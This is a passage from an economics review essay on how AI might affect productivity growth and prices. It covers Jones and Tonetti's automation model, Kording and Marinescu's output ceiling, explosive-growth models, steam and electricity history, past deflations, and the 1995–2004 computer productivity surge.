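Nobody has measured σ between cognitive and physical work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3, based on estimates for capital and labour that mostly run from 0.3 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as an upper limit for substitution between tasks, because firms can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. They also cite the fall since 2000 in the share of income that goes to computers, as expected if σ is below one. With cognitive work at 40% of costs, output rises by 24% if σ is 0.3 and more than triples if it is 0.7, so the gain is very uncertain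 even if the true value is within the range of the estimates. Substitution may also be easier over decades than in the data, for instance if video calls replace flights or better designs need fewer hours of bricklaying.

### Jones and Tonetti's history of automation

Jones and Tonetti replace the fixed division between cheap and expensive tasks with one that shifts over time. In their model, each industry has a set of essential tasks, and a machine or a worker can do each one. Firms automate a task once the machine becomes cheaper than the worker.

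The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because at that moment the two cost the same. Suppose a welding robot and a human welder both cost $20 per car. Replacing the welder saves nothing that day, but the robot may cost $15 per car a few years later, while the welder would have cost $22. Nearly all of the benefit comes from moving tasks to machines that keep improving. The accounting equation is

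TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

Total factor productivity in the US private business sector grew 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti separate the contribution of improving machines from baseline growth, which comes from workers getting better at their tasks and any other source of productivity. They estimate that the baseline contributed at most −0.1 points a year, so improving machines account for all of the growth. Since capital earns about 35% of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers to produce that growth.

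They also estimate that at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks, and those tasks' share of costs would have fallen almost to zero. This suggests that AI's effect on growth depends more on how many new kinds of work it can take over than on further improvement at coding or drafting.

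Official statistics don't record which tasks firms have automated, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. By these estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation proceeded at half the speed ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machine and worker improvement falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the data no longer show that machines improved much faster than people. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat the queries many times. An error in ChatGPT's figures might invalidate the 87% figure, but it would not undermine the general argument about moving tasks to improving machines.

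Physical industries can also become much more productive when someone builds machines that do their tasks. In the industry results, TFP in US agriculture grew 3.3% a year from 1950 to 2021, almost three times as fast as in private business as a whole. TFP in motor vehicle manufacturing grew 1.7% a year from 1987 to 2017, about the same as in the industry that includes software publishing.

### Two simulated futures

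To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output goes to research, new ideas improve the machines, and better machines automate more tasks in both production and research. They simulate the model with two speeds of machine improvement.

If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is then 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. The extra growth averages 0.3 percentage points a year, more than Acemoglu's ceiling but far less than Goldman Sachs's forecast.

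In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than workers. Growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some essential tasks always require people, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Infinite income is impossible in reality. The date marks the point at which the model's growth rate no longer has any limit. In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) presented a new run in which this scenario reaches 13% growth and the slow scenario barely changes.

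The fast scenario requires machines that lay bricks and care for patients to improve as quickly as computers. It also starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the usual US rate, so the economy isn't on that path yet. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture. An economy with AI that is excellent at cognitive work and mediocre at physical work would presumably fall between them.

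The slow scenario is slow only for the first century or so. Its long-run growth rate is

Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly ideas, automation and investment reinforce one another. Jones and Tonetti's figures give Φ = 0.95 and population growth of 1%, so growth eventually reaches 19% a year. If Φ were 0.9, it would reach 9%, and if Φ were above 1, growth would explode. A small error in Φ would completely change the distant future, though it would have much less effect on the next few decades.

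In the slow scenario, long-run growth also depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti suggest that some work may need people for several decades, such as helping a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. If 3% of tasks always require people, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at those tasks. But for the first 75 years, growth is almost the same as it would be if machines could eventually do everything.

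In the model, work done by people keeps getting more expensive relative to automated work. With machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, automated tasks become about 30% cheaper relative to human ones over a decade, even if wages rise no faster than the cost of capital. At the computer industry's rate, they become about 60% cheaper. An industry's own price depends on its mix of tasks, so a highly automated farm could get cheaper relative to a law firm whose clients insist on human lawyers.

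### Kording and Marinescu's ceiling on output

*(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides work into an intelligence sector, which covers cognitive work, and a physical sector, which includes skilled jobs that require a physical presence, such as surgery and classroom teaching. AI easily replaces workers in the intelligence sector, but machines replace them much less easily in the physical sector.

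Kording and Marinescu's model treats the two sectors' outputs as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6. They take that value from estimates for capital and labour in US manufacturing. If physical output stays fixed, adding AI raises total output only towards a ceiling, an effect they call intelligence saturation. For example, even a perfect controller can run a car factory only as fast as its presses and conveyor belts allow.

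The ceiling on output can still be high, at 2.15 times current output if σ is 0.6 and the intelligence sector accounts for 40% of spending. With Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, it is 1.24 times. The ceiling also rises as physical output grows, and workers whom AI replaces can add to that output by moving into physical jobs. With the model's baseline parameters and no extra physical capital, raising the physical workforce from 30% of all workers to 100% increases physical output by about 70%. Output grows much less than the workforce, which more than triples, because the workers have to share the same tools and buildings.

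More equipment would help, but it takes time to build. In *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy*, a version for general readers, Körding and Marinescu note that US manufacturing construction projects worth over $100 million take about two years on average.

Automation can both raise and lower wages. AI that handles a restaurant's purchasing and marketing makes its cooks more valuable, which raises their pay. But former office workers also start looking for kitchen jobs, and each cook produces less when more of them share the same number of stoves. In the baseline model, wages rise when automation directly increases output by a larger percentage than it increases the physical sector's share of jobs, and fall when it increases output by a smaller percentage. Kording and Marinescu find that wages first rise and then fall as AI takes over more of the intelligence sector.

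The fall in wages is much less certain than the ceiling on output. Two of the model's parameters have no direct empirical counterpart, and Kording and Marinescu chose them "to illustrate a hump-shaped wage trajectory". If the physical sector has a weight of 0.35 in total output instead of 0.20, wages rise throughout. The baseline simulation also holds the amount of AI constant while AI takes over more tasks. If the amount of AI instead doubles every six months, wages never fall. The same is true if it doubles every 24 months, unless the two sectors' outputs are substitutes, with a σ of 1.33. On the other hand, the model assumes that workers can change jobs at no cost, so it probably understates the losses of workers displaced by AI.

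Kording and Marinescu's production function implies prices, though their paper doesn't report them. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.6, doubling intelligence output relative to physical output lowers the relative price of intelligence by 69% and relative spending on it by 37%. As long as intelligence output keeps growing faster, physical goods and services keep getting more expensive relative to the average. Workers don't necessarily benefit. If wages fall because too many people are competing for physical jobs, the extra revenue from higher prices goes to the owners of restaurants, buildings and machinery.

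### Is automation about to speed up?

The blogger behind Bayesian Investor accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The blogger thinks robots will match typical human workers at general-purpose labour around 2030. If they do, Jones and Tonetti's long tail of human tasks mostly disappears within a few years. The historical data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show whether general-purpose AI has broken the old trend.

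In Jones and Tonetti's equations, if capital's share of income stays constant and σ is 0.3, growth per person is roughly 0.5% plus 1.43 times the automation rate. The automation rate is the fraction of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. The historical rate of 1.7% gives growth of about 3%, before a small deduction for other factors. At that rate, automating half of the remaining tasks takes 40 years. Growth of 30% requires an automation rate of about 21%, twelve times the historical rate, which would automate half of the remaining tasks in three years. Those remaining tasks would include most of the physical ones.

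The forecast therefore depends mostly on robots. Bayesian Investor expects AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks to carry over to physical work. Robot software may well improve at a similar pace, but someone still has to manufacture the robots, and Kording and Marinescu think robot costs will keep falling much more slowly than AI costs.

They also point out that if robots learn to do some physical work, the intelligence and physical sectors can be relabelled as a "machine domain" and a "human domain", with the same equations. That is true, but the relabelling gives up much of the original conclusion. In the limiting case with σ at 0.5, moving from 40% to 90% of the economy in the machine domain raises the gain from 67% to tenfold. The gain still has a ceiling, but it is too high to reassure anyone who worries about a drastic economic transformation.

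Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes several other objections to Jones and Tonetti's model. One is that new ideas in the model improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would direct their research at the bottlenecks. The Baumol effect strengthens this objection, because a machine that rewires houses becomes a much more attractive product if electricians become three times as expensive relative to software. However, high prices can't guarantee that such a machine is possible. Expensive childcare and nursing have attracted many entrepreneurs, but none has produced a machine that replaces the staff.

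Coey also doubts that research will keep working as it has. The model sets a parameter φ to −2, which means each new idea makes the next one considerably harder to find. AI that searches and combines earlier work might raise φ. If φ rose to −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the slow scenario would go from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would eventually explode. Nobody knows what AI will do to φ, which seriously weakens the slow scenario's long-run forecast. The forecast for the next decade or two is less affected, because new ideas still need time to become machines.

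Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number can grow much faster than the human population. This would change the results less than it may seem, because capital in the model can already fully replace workers in any task it can do. Digital workers would speed up growth if they multiplied quickly or took over tasks that other machines couldn't do, but they wouldn't end a shortage of plumbers.

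### Models of explosive growth

Jones and Tonetti list several works that take the possibility of explosive growth seriously, including Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) and Epoch AI (2025), the research group behind the GATE model. In these, AI automates both the production of goods and research. Once machines can do every task, output no longer depends on the number of workers, and doubling the stock of machines doubles output. The growth rate of the machine stock is then

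investment share × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy invests 20% of its output, produces $0.40 a year per dollar of capital, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. It therefore grows 3% a year. If better technology doubles output per dollar of capital, growth rises to 11%. If technology keeps improving, the growth rate keeps rising, which is why growth explodes.

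Bayesian Investor's 30% growth rate would require $1.75 of output a year per dollar of capital, more than four times the current figure. If the economy invested half of its output, $0.70 would be enough. Neither figure is obviously impossible, but both require factories, robots and power plants to pay for themselves far faster than they do now, so removing human labour as a weak link wouldn't by itself bring 30% growth.

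Critics of these models point to other weak links, such as human checking of AI's work. Explosive growth requires automating every essential task, and *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this checking would be the last of these, so even 1% of essential human oversight would prevent a singularity. The limiting-case formula suggests that this may not limit prosperity much. If tasks that account for 99% of costs became free, output would rise about sevenfold with σ at 0.3 and a hundredfold with σ at 0.5. Growth could be extraordinary for decades before output reached a ceiling. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough.

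Energy, minerals and land would remain scarce even if robots did all the work. Bayesian Investor expects energy to become one of the main limits after 2030, and Conversable Economist points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources. If robots did all the work, σ would still matter, but it would measure how well machines can replace land and raw materials. Plastering and accounting would both become cheap, and the Baumol effect would instead raise the relative price of things like well-located building plots.

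## Steam, electricity and falling prices, 1870 to 1930

Growth models can't show how long a new technology takes to raise productivity, or what then happens to the general price level. The usual precedents for AI are steam and electricity, general-purpose technologies that did physical work from the start, driving pumps, looms, trains and machine tools.

### Steam's slow start

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) estimates how much steam added to British labour productivity growth in each period from 1760 to 1910. It uses growth accounting, which splits the contribution into two parts. The first is the growth in steam horsepower per worker, multiplied by the share of national income that came from steam engines. From 1870 to 1910, horsepower per worker grew 3.9% a year and income from engines was 2.2% of the national total, so this part came to about 0.09 percentage points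 a year. The second is the saving to the economy as each horsepower became cheaper to run. Crafts made similar estimates for railways and added them to those for engines in mines and factories.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

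*Contribution to British labour productivity growth, in percentage points a year, from Crafts.*

Steam added almost nothing to productivity growth during the Industrial Revolution. As late as 1830 it supplied no more power than water did, and steam engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital stock. The early low-pressure engines burned so much coal that water remained the better choice for many mills. One horsepower of steam cost a typical Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engineers then learned to build safe high-pressure boilers, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910.

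Crafts puts the delay between Watt's engine and steam's main effect at about 80 years, though the published version of the paper (Crafts 2004) dates the peak to about 100 years after Watt's engine. Even then the effect was modest. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will raise annual productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points, about four times what steam contributed in its best two decades. Crafts didn't count indirect benefits, such as larger factories and more concentrated industry, but he thinks they also came mostly after 1850.

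Railways accounted for about two thirds of steam's peak contribution. The first major line opened in 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, so steam's largest effect came from a use that took two generations to develop. Steam took longer to reach other physical industries. In 1870, mining and cotton mills still used almost half of all steam power, and farms used hardly any.

### Electric motors and the redesigned factory

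Electricity spread faster than steam, but it also took decades to affect productivity. The first central power stations opened in 1881, and in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in US factories. That share passed 50% around 1919 and was nearly 80% by 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

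He attributes the delay to the design of factories. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners at first added electric motors to this system, with each motor turning one section of shaft for a group of machines. This "group drive" changed little about the building or the flow of work.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-storey building, with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through faster, and a manager could rearrange one department without stopping the rest. But few owners would tear down a factory that still worked. They switched in large numbers only in the 1920s, when regional utilities had made electricity much cheaper and an investment boom was paying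 for new plants.

Total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which David and Wright take as a sign of a common cause. They also found that capital productivity rose more in industries that electrified more.

Higher wages also contributed to the surge. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50–70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. David and Wright think the surge needed both electricity and higher wages, so electricity alone would probably have produced a smaller one.

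Physical industries also benefited unequally. Over the decade, TFP rose 76% in manufacturing and 41% in mining, but only 14% in farming. Electric motors suited work done indoors in one place, and growing wheat involved little such work.

*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the dynamo to explain why some technologies raise growth for longer than others. A light bulb makes workers more productive once, and its effect on growth ends when every workplace has one. The dynamo led to a series of further inventions, including the new factory layouts, and each raised growth for a time. Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI also leads to further inventions, and that it makes research itself more efficient, as the microscope did. They add that it will raise productivity growth above its recent trend only if it contributes more than earlier waves of computing,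 whose effects are now fading.

The precedents of steam and electricity suggest a wait of 40 to 80 years. Two cases are too few to predict AI's timing, and AI runs on computers and networks that firms already own. The dynamo's history is more useful as a warning that early evidence can understate a technology's effects. A study of group drive in 1905 would have found a modest saving on power, but most of electricity's effects came later.

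### The long price fall of 1873 to 1896

The price of steam power fell by half relative to other prices between 1870 and 1910. The general price level was almost the same in both years, with the British price index that Crafts used at 101.5 in 1870 and 100.2 in 1910. In between, the index fell for more than twenty years and then recovered.

The best-known case of deflation in a growing economy is Britain between 1873 and 1896, when wholesale prices fell by close to a third, or about 1.7% a year. Selgin (1997), in *Less Than Zero*, reproduces national income figures from Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz in which the average price of everything Britain produced fell more slowly, by 1.1% a year. Real output grew 2.2% a year, and real income per head rose by a third over the period. People at the time called it the "Great Depression", but Selgin says that a depression of anything except prices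 "appears to be a myth". He reports that incomes rose even more in the United States, Germany, France and Italy.

In Selgin's own table, total money income fell by 11% from 1873 to 1879, prices fell by 17%, and real income per head hardly changed. Money income per head fell by 16% in those six years, though Selgin describes the decline as very gradual. Part of these declines came from the end of a boom, since prices had jumped in the two years before 1873. The benign deflation came later, between 1880 and 1896, when prices fell by only 0.6% a year and real income per head grew by 1.8% a year.

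Historians have two main explanations for the price fall. Selgin attributes a large part of it to cheaper production. He quotes the historian David Landes on a "harvest" of technological advances more general and radical than any before. Railways and steamships also brought distant grain and meat to European markets.

The other explanation is a shortage of money. Under the gold standard, a central bank had to exchange its notes for gold at a fixed price, so it couldn't let the amount of money grow much faster than its gold reserves. In the 1870s Germany, the United States and other countries moved to gold, which increased the demand for it. The supply grew slowly until South African mines expanded in the 1890s, and prices began to rise soon afterwards.

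The explanations based on technology and gold are compatible, because prices depend on how fast spending grows compared with output. British spending grew about 1.1% a year and output 2.2%, so prices had to fall about 1.1% a year. Technology helps explain why output grew, and gold helps explain why spending grew more slowly.

Crafts's figures support gold as the explanation for the timing of the fall in prices. British total factor productivity grew 0.75% a year from 1873 to 1899, the same rate as from 1831 to 1873, so faster productivity growth at home can't explain why prices began to fall. Faster productivity growth abroad may still have contributed, since Britain imported much of its food and raw materials.

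### Who lost

Deflation hurts people who owe a fixed amount of money. Suppose an American farmer borrowed $1,000 when wheat sold for $1 a bushel, so the debt equaled 1,000 bushels. If wheat fell to 70 cents, the debt would equal 1,429 bushels, and the farmer would have to grow 43% more wheat to earn the same number of dollars. Some farmers managed that with new land and machinery. But much of the fall in grain prices came from cheaper transport, which exposed farmers to more competition without making their land more productive.

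Lenders gained what the farmers lost. American farmers campaigned for the government to coin silver as well as gold, which would have increased the money supply and raised prices. The issue dominated the 1896 presidential election. In Britain, farming suffered in the late 1870s and the iron industry from the 1880s, partly because of foreign competition. Complaints from both industries help explain why so many people thought the whole country was in a depression.

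Most wage earners did well because their money wages did not fall with prices, so the same pay bought more. Selgin cites the economist Arthur Pigou, who pointed out in 1924 that real wages stopped rising after the late 1890s, just when prices began to increase.

### Fast productivity growth and stable prices in the 1920s

Faster productivity growth does not always lower the general price level much, and US prices barely changed in the 1920s. In the figures that Selgin reproduces, the average price of US output fell by 0.9% in total between 1923 and 1929, while real income per head rose 13%.

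Prices held steady because spending grew about as fast as output. The main measure of the US money stock rose 4.6% a year from 1921 to 1929. This resembles the earlier worked example in which a central bank lets spending rise with productivity, except that wages in the 1920s didn't rise to match. Selgin cites figures showing that total wages grew only about 6% from 1923 to 1929. Profits at a sample of 99 industrial companies rose from $416 million in 1924 to $1,065 million in 1929. This suggests that firms kept much of the gain, although a sample of large companies can't represent all of business.

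Selgin calls this "relative inflation" because prices rose relative to the cost of production, even though they didn't rise outright. He argues that the Federal Reserve should have let prices fall. He thinks that by keeping them up, it held interest rates too low and widened profits, which fed the stock market boom that ended in the crash of 1929.

Defenders of stable prices draw the opposite conclusion, saying that the policy failed only when the Fed abandoned it after 1929 and let prices collapse. Selgin agrees that the later deflation made the depression much worse, and thinks the boom of the 1920s contributed only a little to the depression's length and severity. His claim about the crash is harder to test, because share prices can rise too far for many reasons, and almost any central bank would have seen low inflation as a success.

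### Does deflation cause depressions?

Collapsing demand, not cheaper production, caused the deflation of the Great Depression. Between 1929 and 1933, US consumer prices fell by almost a quarter, output fell by almost a third, and unemployment rose from 3% to 25%. A price index alone isn't enough to tell the two kinds of deflation apart, but output usually is, because it falls when demand collapses and rises when production gets cheaper.

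Kehoe and Atkeson (2004), in *Deflation and Depression*, compared inflation with output growth in 17 countries over more than a century and found virtually no link outside the 1930s. Institut Molinari's *Environ 90% / Nearly 90%* summarises their finding that about 90% of deflation periods outside the 1930s did not end in depression. Even for the 1930s, the evidence of a link was weak. Across 16 countries from 1930 to 1934, each extra percentage point of annual deflation went with 0.4 points less growth, but the standard error was 0.28, too large to rule out chance.

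Such tests may wrongly fit a straight line to a curved relationship. *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link* (Benhabib, 2006) allows growth to rise with inflation up to a moderate rate and fall after that. If that is the true pattern, data from countries with very high inflation could hide the harm from deflation, because those countries grow slowly too.

The largest study, the BIS paper *The costs of deflations* (Borio, Erdem and colleagues, 2015), deals with this partly by comparing periods in up to 38 economies from 1870 to 2013. It compares growth in years of rising prices with growth in years of falling prices. For lasting deflations, in which prices stayed below their peak for at least five years, it compares growth in the five years before and after the peak.

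| Period | Share of years with falling prices | Growth when prices fell | Growth when prices rose | Change in growth after a lasting peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 44% | 1.5 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| 1920–1938 | 46% | 0.5 | 3.5 | −3.6 |
| 1947–2013 | 5% | 3.2 | 2.7 | +0.3 |

*Growth is in real GDP per head, % a year; the last column is in percentage points. From Borio and colleagues.*

Only the differences for 1920–1938 are statistically significant. The results for the gold standard years agree with earlier research, including that of Michael Bordo and Andrew Filardo, who in 2005 called such deflations "good". *Deflation and Economic Growth* (2017), which uses about 150 years of data from 20 countries, also treats the Great Depression as an outlier.

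Borio and colleagues then added house and share prices to the analysis. In the five years after a peak in either, total growth was about 10 percentage points lower. Once they accounted for these prices, lasting falls in consumer prices had no significant link with slower growth, even between the wars. This suggests that collapsing asset prices caused much of the damage that people blame on deflation.

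These tests combine deflations caused by abundant supply with those caused by weak demand, so a weak average link doesn't show that either kind is harmless. The post-war result for lasting deflations is based on four episodes. Most of the deflations were mild. Lasting ones averaged 2.5% a year under the gold standard and 0.6% after the war, far below the 8–15% a year implied by Khosla's forecasts. During the Great Depression, prices fell about 5% a year.

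### Selgin's case for letting prices fall

Selgin proposes a "productivity norm", under which central banks let the general price level move in the opposite direction to productivity. If productivity grows 2% a year, prices fall 2% a year and average money wages stay roughly flat. If a war or failed harvest lowers productivity, prices rise. The central bank still has to prevent deflation caused by falling demand, so the rule would have required it to create money in the early 1930s. Selgin calculates that under this rule US prices would have roughly halved between 1948 and 1976, instead of almost tripling.

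One advantage of letting prices fall is that fewer of them have to change. If AI makes accounting cheaper to provide, accountants cut their fees, and the central bank doesn't have to push up other prices and wages to compensate.

The main objection to falling prices is that they hurt debtors. Selgin answers it with an example from Samuel Bailey, an English writer of the 1830s. A lends B £100 for a year, and prices unexpectedly fall by half. If they fell because people spent less, B has to repay twice as much in goods and is poorer. If they fell because everyone became twice as productive, B still repays twice as much in goods, but can produce them with the same effort as before. A shares in the productivity gain, and B misses only the extra gain that stable prices would have brought.

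Kevin Dowd, another economist, asks why lenders deserve that share. Keynes thought stable prices had the advantage of reducing the burden of debt as the economy grows. Selgin concedes that fairness can't settle the matter. He argues that if borrowers and lenders had foreseen the improvement, they would have agreed on a higher real interest rate, and falling prices deliver roughly that rate.

Bailey's example works because B becomes as productive as everyone else. The indebted wheat farmers often didn't, and many people might not in an AI boom. A bookkeeper who loses a job to software still has a mortgage, and under Selgin's rule the average money wage no longer rises to make the payments easier. The objection is therefore strongest when the gains are uneven.

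Borio and colleagues tested whether debt made past deflations worse. They found no sign that falling consumer prices did more damage where debt was higher, but they did find that falling house prices did more damage after a credit boom. The amounts help explain the difference. They estimate that three years of 1% deflation would add about $1.1 trillion to the real value of US debt, and lenders would gain what borrowers lost. In the 2008 crisis, Americans lost about $9.1 trillion on housing and $11.3 trillion on shares. The test is only exploratory because records of debt before the Second World War are poor.

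Interest rates are another concern, because a central bank can't cut its rate far below zero. Selgin replies that productivity growth raises the real return on investment. In his example, machines earn 5% a year at constant prices, and then their output starts to grow 4% a year. The interest rate stays at 5%, well above zero, if prices fall 4% a year, and rises to 9.2% if the central bank holds prices steady. That answers the objection in normal times, but in a recession a central bank can cut further from 9.2% than from 5%.

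A milder version of the rule avoids most of these problems. In *Some thoughts on Selgin's productivity norm* (The Money Illusion), the economist Scott Sumner suggests that the central bank could aim for money wages to grow 2% a year, which would keep inflation at about zero on average. If AI raised productivity growth to 3.5%, prices would fall by about 1.5% a year, about as fast as British wholesale prices fell after 1873.

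### Money without gold

A central bank that no longer has to exchange its notes for gold can create as much money as it chooses, so a shortage of gold alone no longer causes a long price fall like that of 1873 to 1896. The 38 economies in the BIS study had 33 lasting deflations under the classical gold standard and only four between 1947 and 2013, although productivity grew in both periods.

Two of those four were in Japan, where consumer prices fell by a total of 4% between 1998 and 2012, even though the central bank kept interest rates near zero for most of that time. The deflation followed a collapse in land and share prices and wasn't caused by productivity growth. Japan's output per head grew only 6% from 1991 to 2000, mostly before prices began to fall, compared with 26% in the United States. From 2000 to 2013 it grew 10%, close to the US figure of 12%.

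## Computers, the internet and inflation, 1970 to 2005

Economists and central bankers compare AI with computers more often than with any earlier technology. Computers spread mostly after the gold standard ended, so the Federal Reserve could respond to them much as it can to AI. Computing also got cheaper far faster than steam power or electricity. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) estimates that the price of computing power fell about 40% a year relative to other prices from 1969 to 2005. At that rate, calculations that cost $1,000 in 1969 would have cost about a thousandth of a cent in 2005. Electricity's price fell only 6% a year relative to wages in its first half-century.

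US productivity grew slowly for most of that time, with output per hour rising about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox.

The small number of computers explains much of the paradox. If income from computers is 0.5% of national income and computing per hour of work grows 20% a year, the same arithmetic as for steam gives a rise in productivity growth of only 0.1 percentage points. Nordhaus puts computers, software and office equipment at 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 and 2.3% in 2000, so their rapid improvement mattered to the whole economy only late in the century.

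### The surge of 1995 to 2004

Productivity then grew at twice its old rate for nine years before slowing to the old rate again. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) used growth accounting to split each period's growth into its sources. Information technology (IT) here means computers, software, communications equipment and the chips inside them.

| Source of growth | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
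|---|---|---|---|
| Using IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Efficiency gains in other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other equipment, workers' skills and the rest | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| **Labour productivity growth** | **1.56** | **3.06** | **1.56** |

*US business outside farming, in percentage points a year, from Byrne and colleagues.*

A bank that buys more computers for each employee adds to the "using" line, and a chip factory that gets more chips from the same workers and equipment adds to the "making" line. The two lines account for about half of the 1.5-point acceleration, in almost equal parts. Nearly all of the rest came from efficiency gains outside the IT industries. Growth accounting can measure the size of these gains but not their causes. Some may still be due to computers, because when a retailer reorganises its warehouses around new software,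 the method counts most of the benefit as general efficiency.

Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, found that IT more than accounted for the acceleration in productivity between 1995 and 2000. After 2000 its contribution shrank, yet productivity growth rose further. They found that the industries whose profits had fallen most by 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the next few years, and therefore attribute part of the later gain to cost cutting, which firms can't keep repeating indefinitely.

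Estimates of efficiency gains in IT production are less reliable than they appear. Growth accountants infer efficiency gains in chipmaking from how fast chip prices fall relative to costs. Oliner and colleagues cite evidence that chipmakers' profit margins narrowed between 1995 and 2001, so some of the apparent improvement in technology was due to lower margins. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that errors in measuring import and export prices account for about an eighth of the pickup in labour productivity growth.

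Outside the IT industries, retail and wholesale trade were among the biggest contributors to the acceleration in productivity growth. The McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, concluded in 2001 that six industries accounted for nearly all of it: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecoms, chips and computer manufacturing. Oliner and colleagues mention Walmart's supply-chain technology as a well-known success. Walmart used computers to track stock and schedule deliveries, so the same lorries and warehouses could handle more goods. Computers therefore raised productivity in some work that moves physical things, mostly by organising it better.

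### Why the surge ended

Few economists predicted the slowdown. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, who also credit IT with much of the late-1990s boom, projected that private-sector productivity would grow about 2.5% a year over the following decade. In Byrne and colleagues' data, growth from 2004 to 2012 was about a percentage point lower.

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) found that the cost of computing kept falling at its old pace until the mid-2010s, about ten years after productivity growth had slowed. This is a problem for any forecast that infers faster growth directly from cheaper AI. Productivity growth may have slowed because firms had finished the most valuable reorganisations that cheap computing allowed, though growth accounting can't confirm that.

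The United States also lost much of the gain from making computers. The share of business output that came from computer hardware, communications equipment and chips fell more than 70% from its peak in 2000, largely because manufacturers moved production abroad. Foreign factories also make many of the most advanced AI chips, so the US gain from AI will probably depend more on using it than on making the hardware.

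### The productivity J-curve

Another explanation for the Solow paradox is that the statistics miss much of the investment that a new technology requires. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed this idea in a 2021 paper and named it the productivity J-curve.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. It buys new software, and ten of them spend a year redesigning the work and training the others. Output falls to 90 units. Statisticians count all 100 employees' hours but don't count the redesign as output, so measured total factor productivity (TFP) falls 10%. If the redesign is worth as much as the ten lost units, true productivity hasn't changed.

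The next year all 100 employees return to production and make 115 units. Measured TFP is now 15% above its starting level. But the redesign is an asset, like a machine, and some of the extra output is the return on it. If that return is five units, the true efficiency gain is 10%, so the measured 15% overstates it. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

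Oliner and colleagues cite an estimate that US businesses spent about $1 trillion a year between 2000 and 2003 on intangible assets that the national accounts left out, nearly as much as the business investment the accounts included. When they added intangibles to their calculations, growth looked stronger in 1995–2000 and weaker after 2000, as the theory predicts. However, they inferred most of the intangible investment from firms' spending on IT, so the result partly reflects their assumption that the two move together.

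Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson used share prices instead. Investors valued firms with a lot of computer capital at far more than the computers had cost, which suggests those firms owned other assets that the accounts missed. Counting these assets raised the estimated level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. But share prices can be too high, which would exaggerate the value of the hidden assets. And since the correction was still growing in 2017, it doesn't show that the 1995–2004 surge was the upward part of the J.

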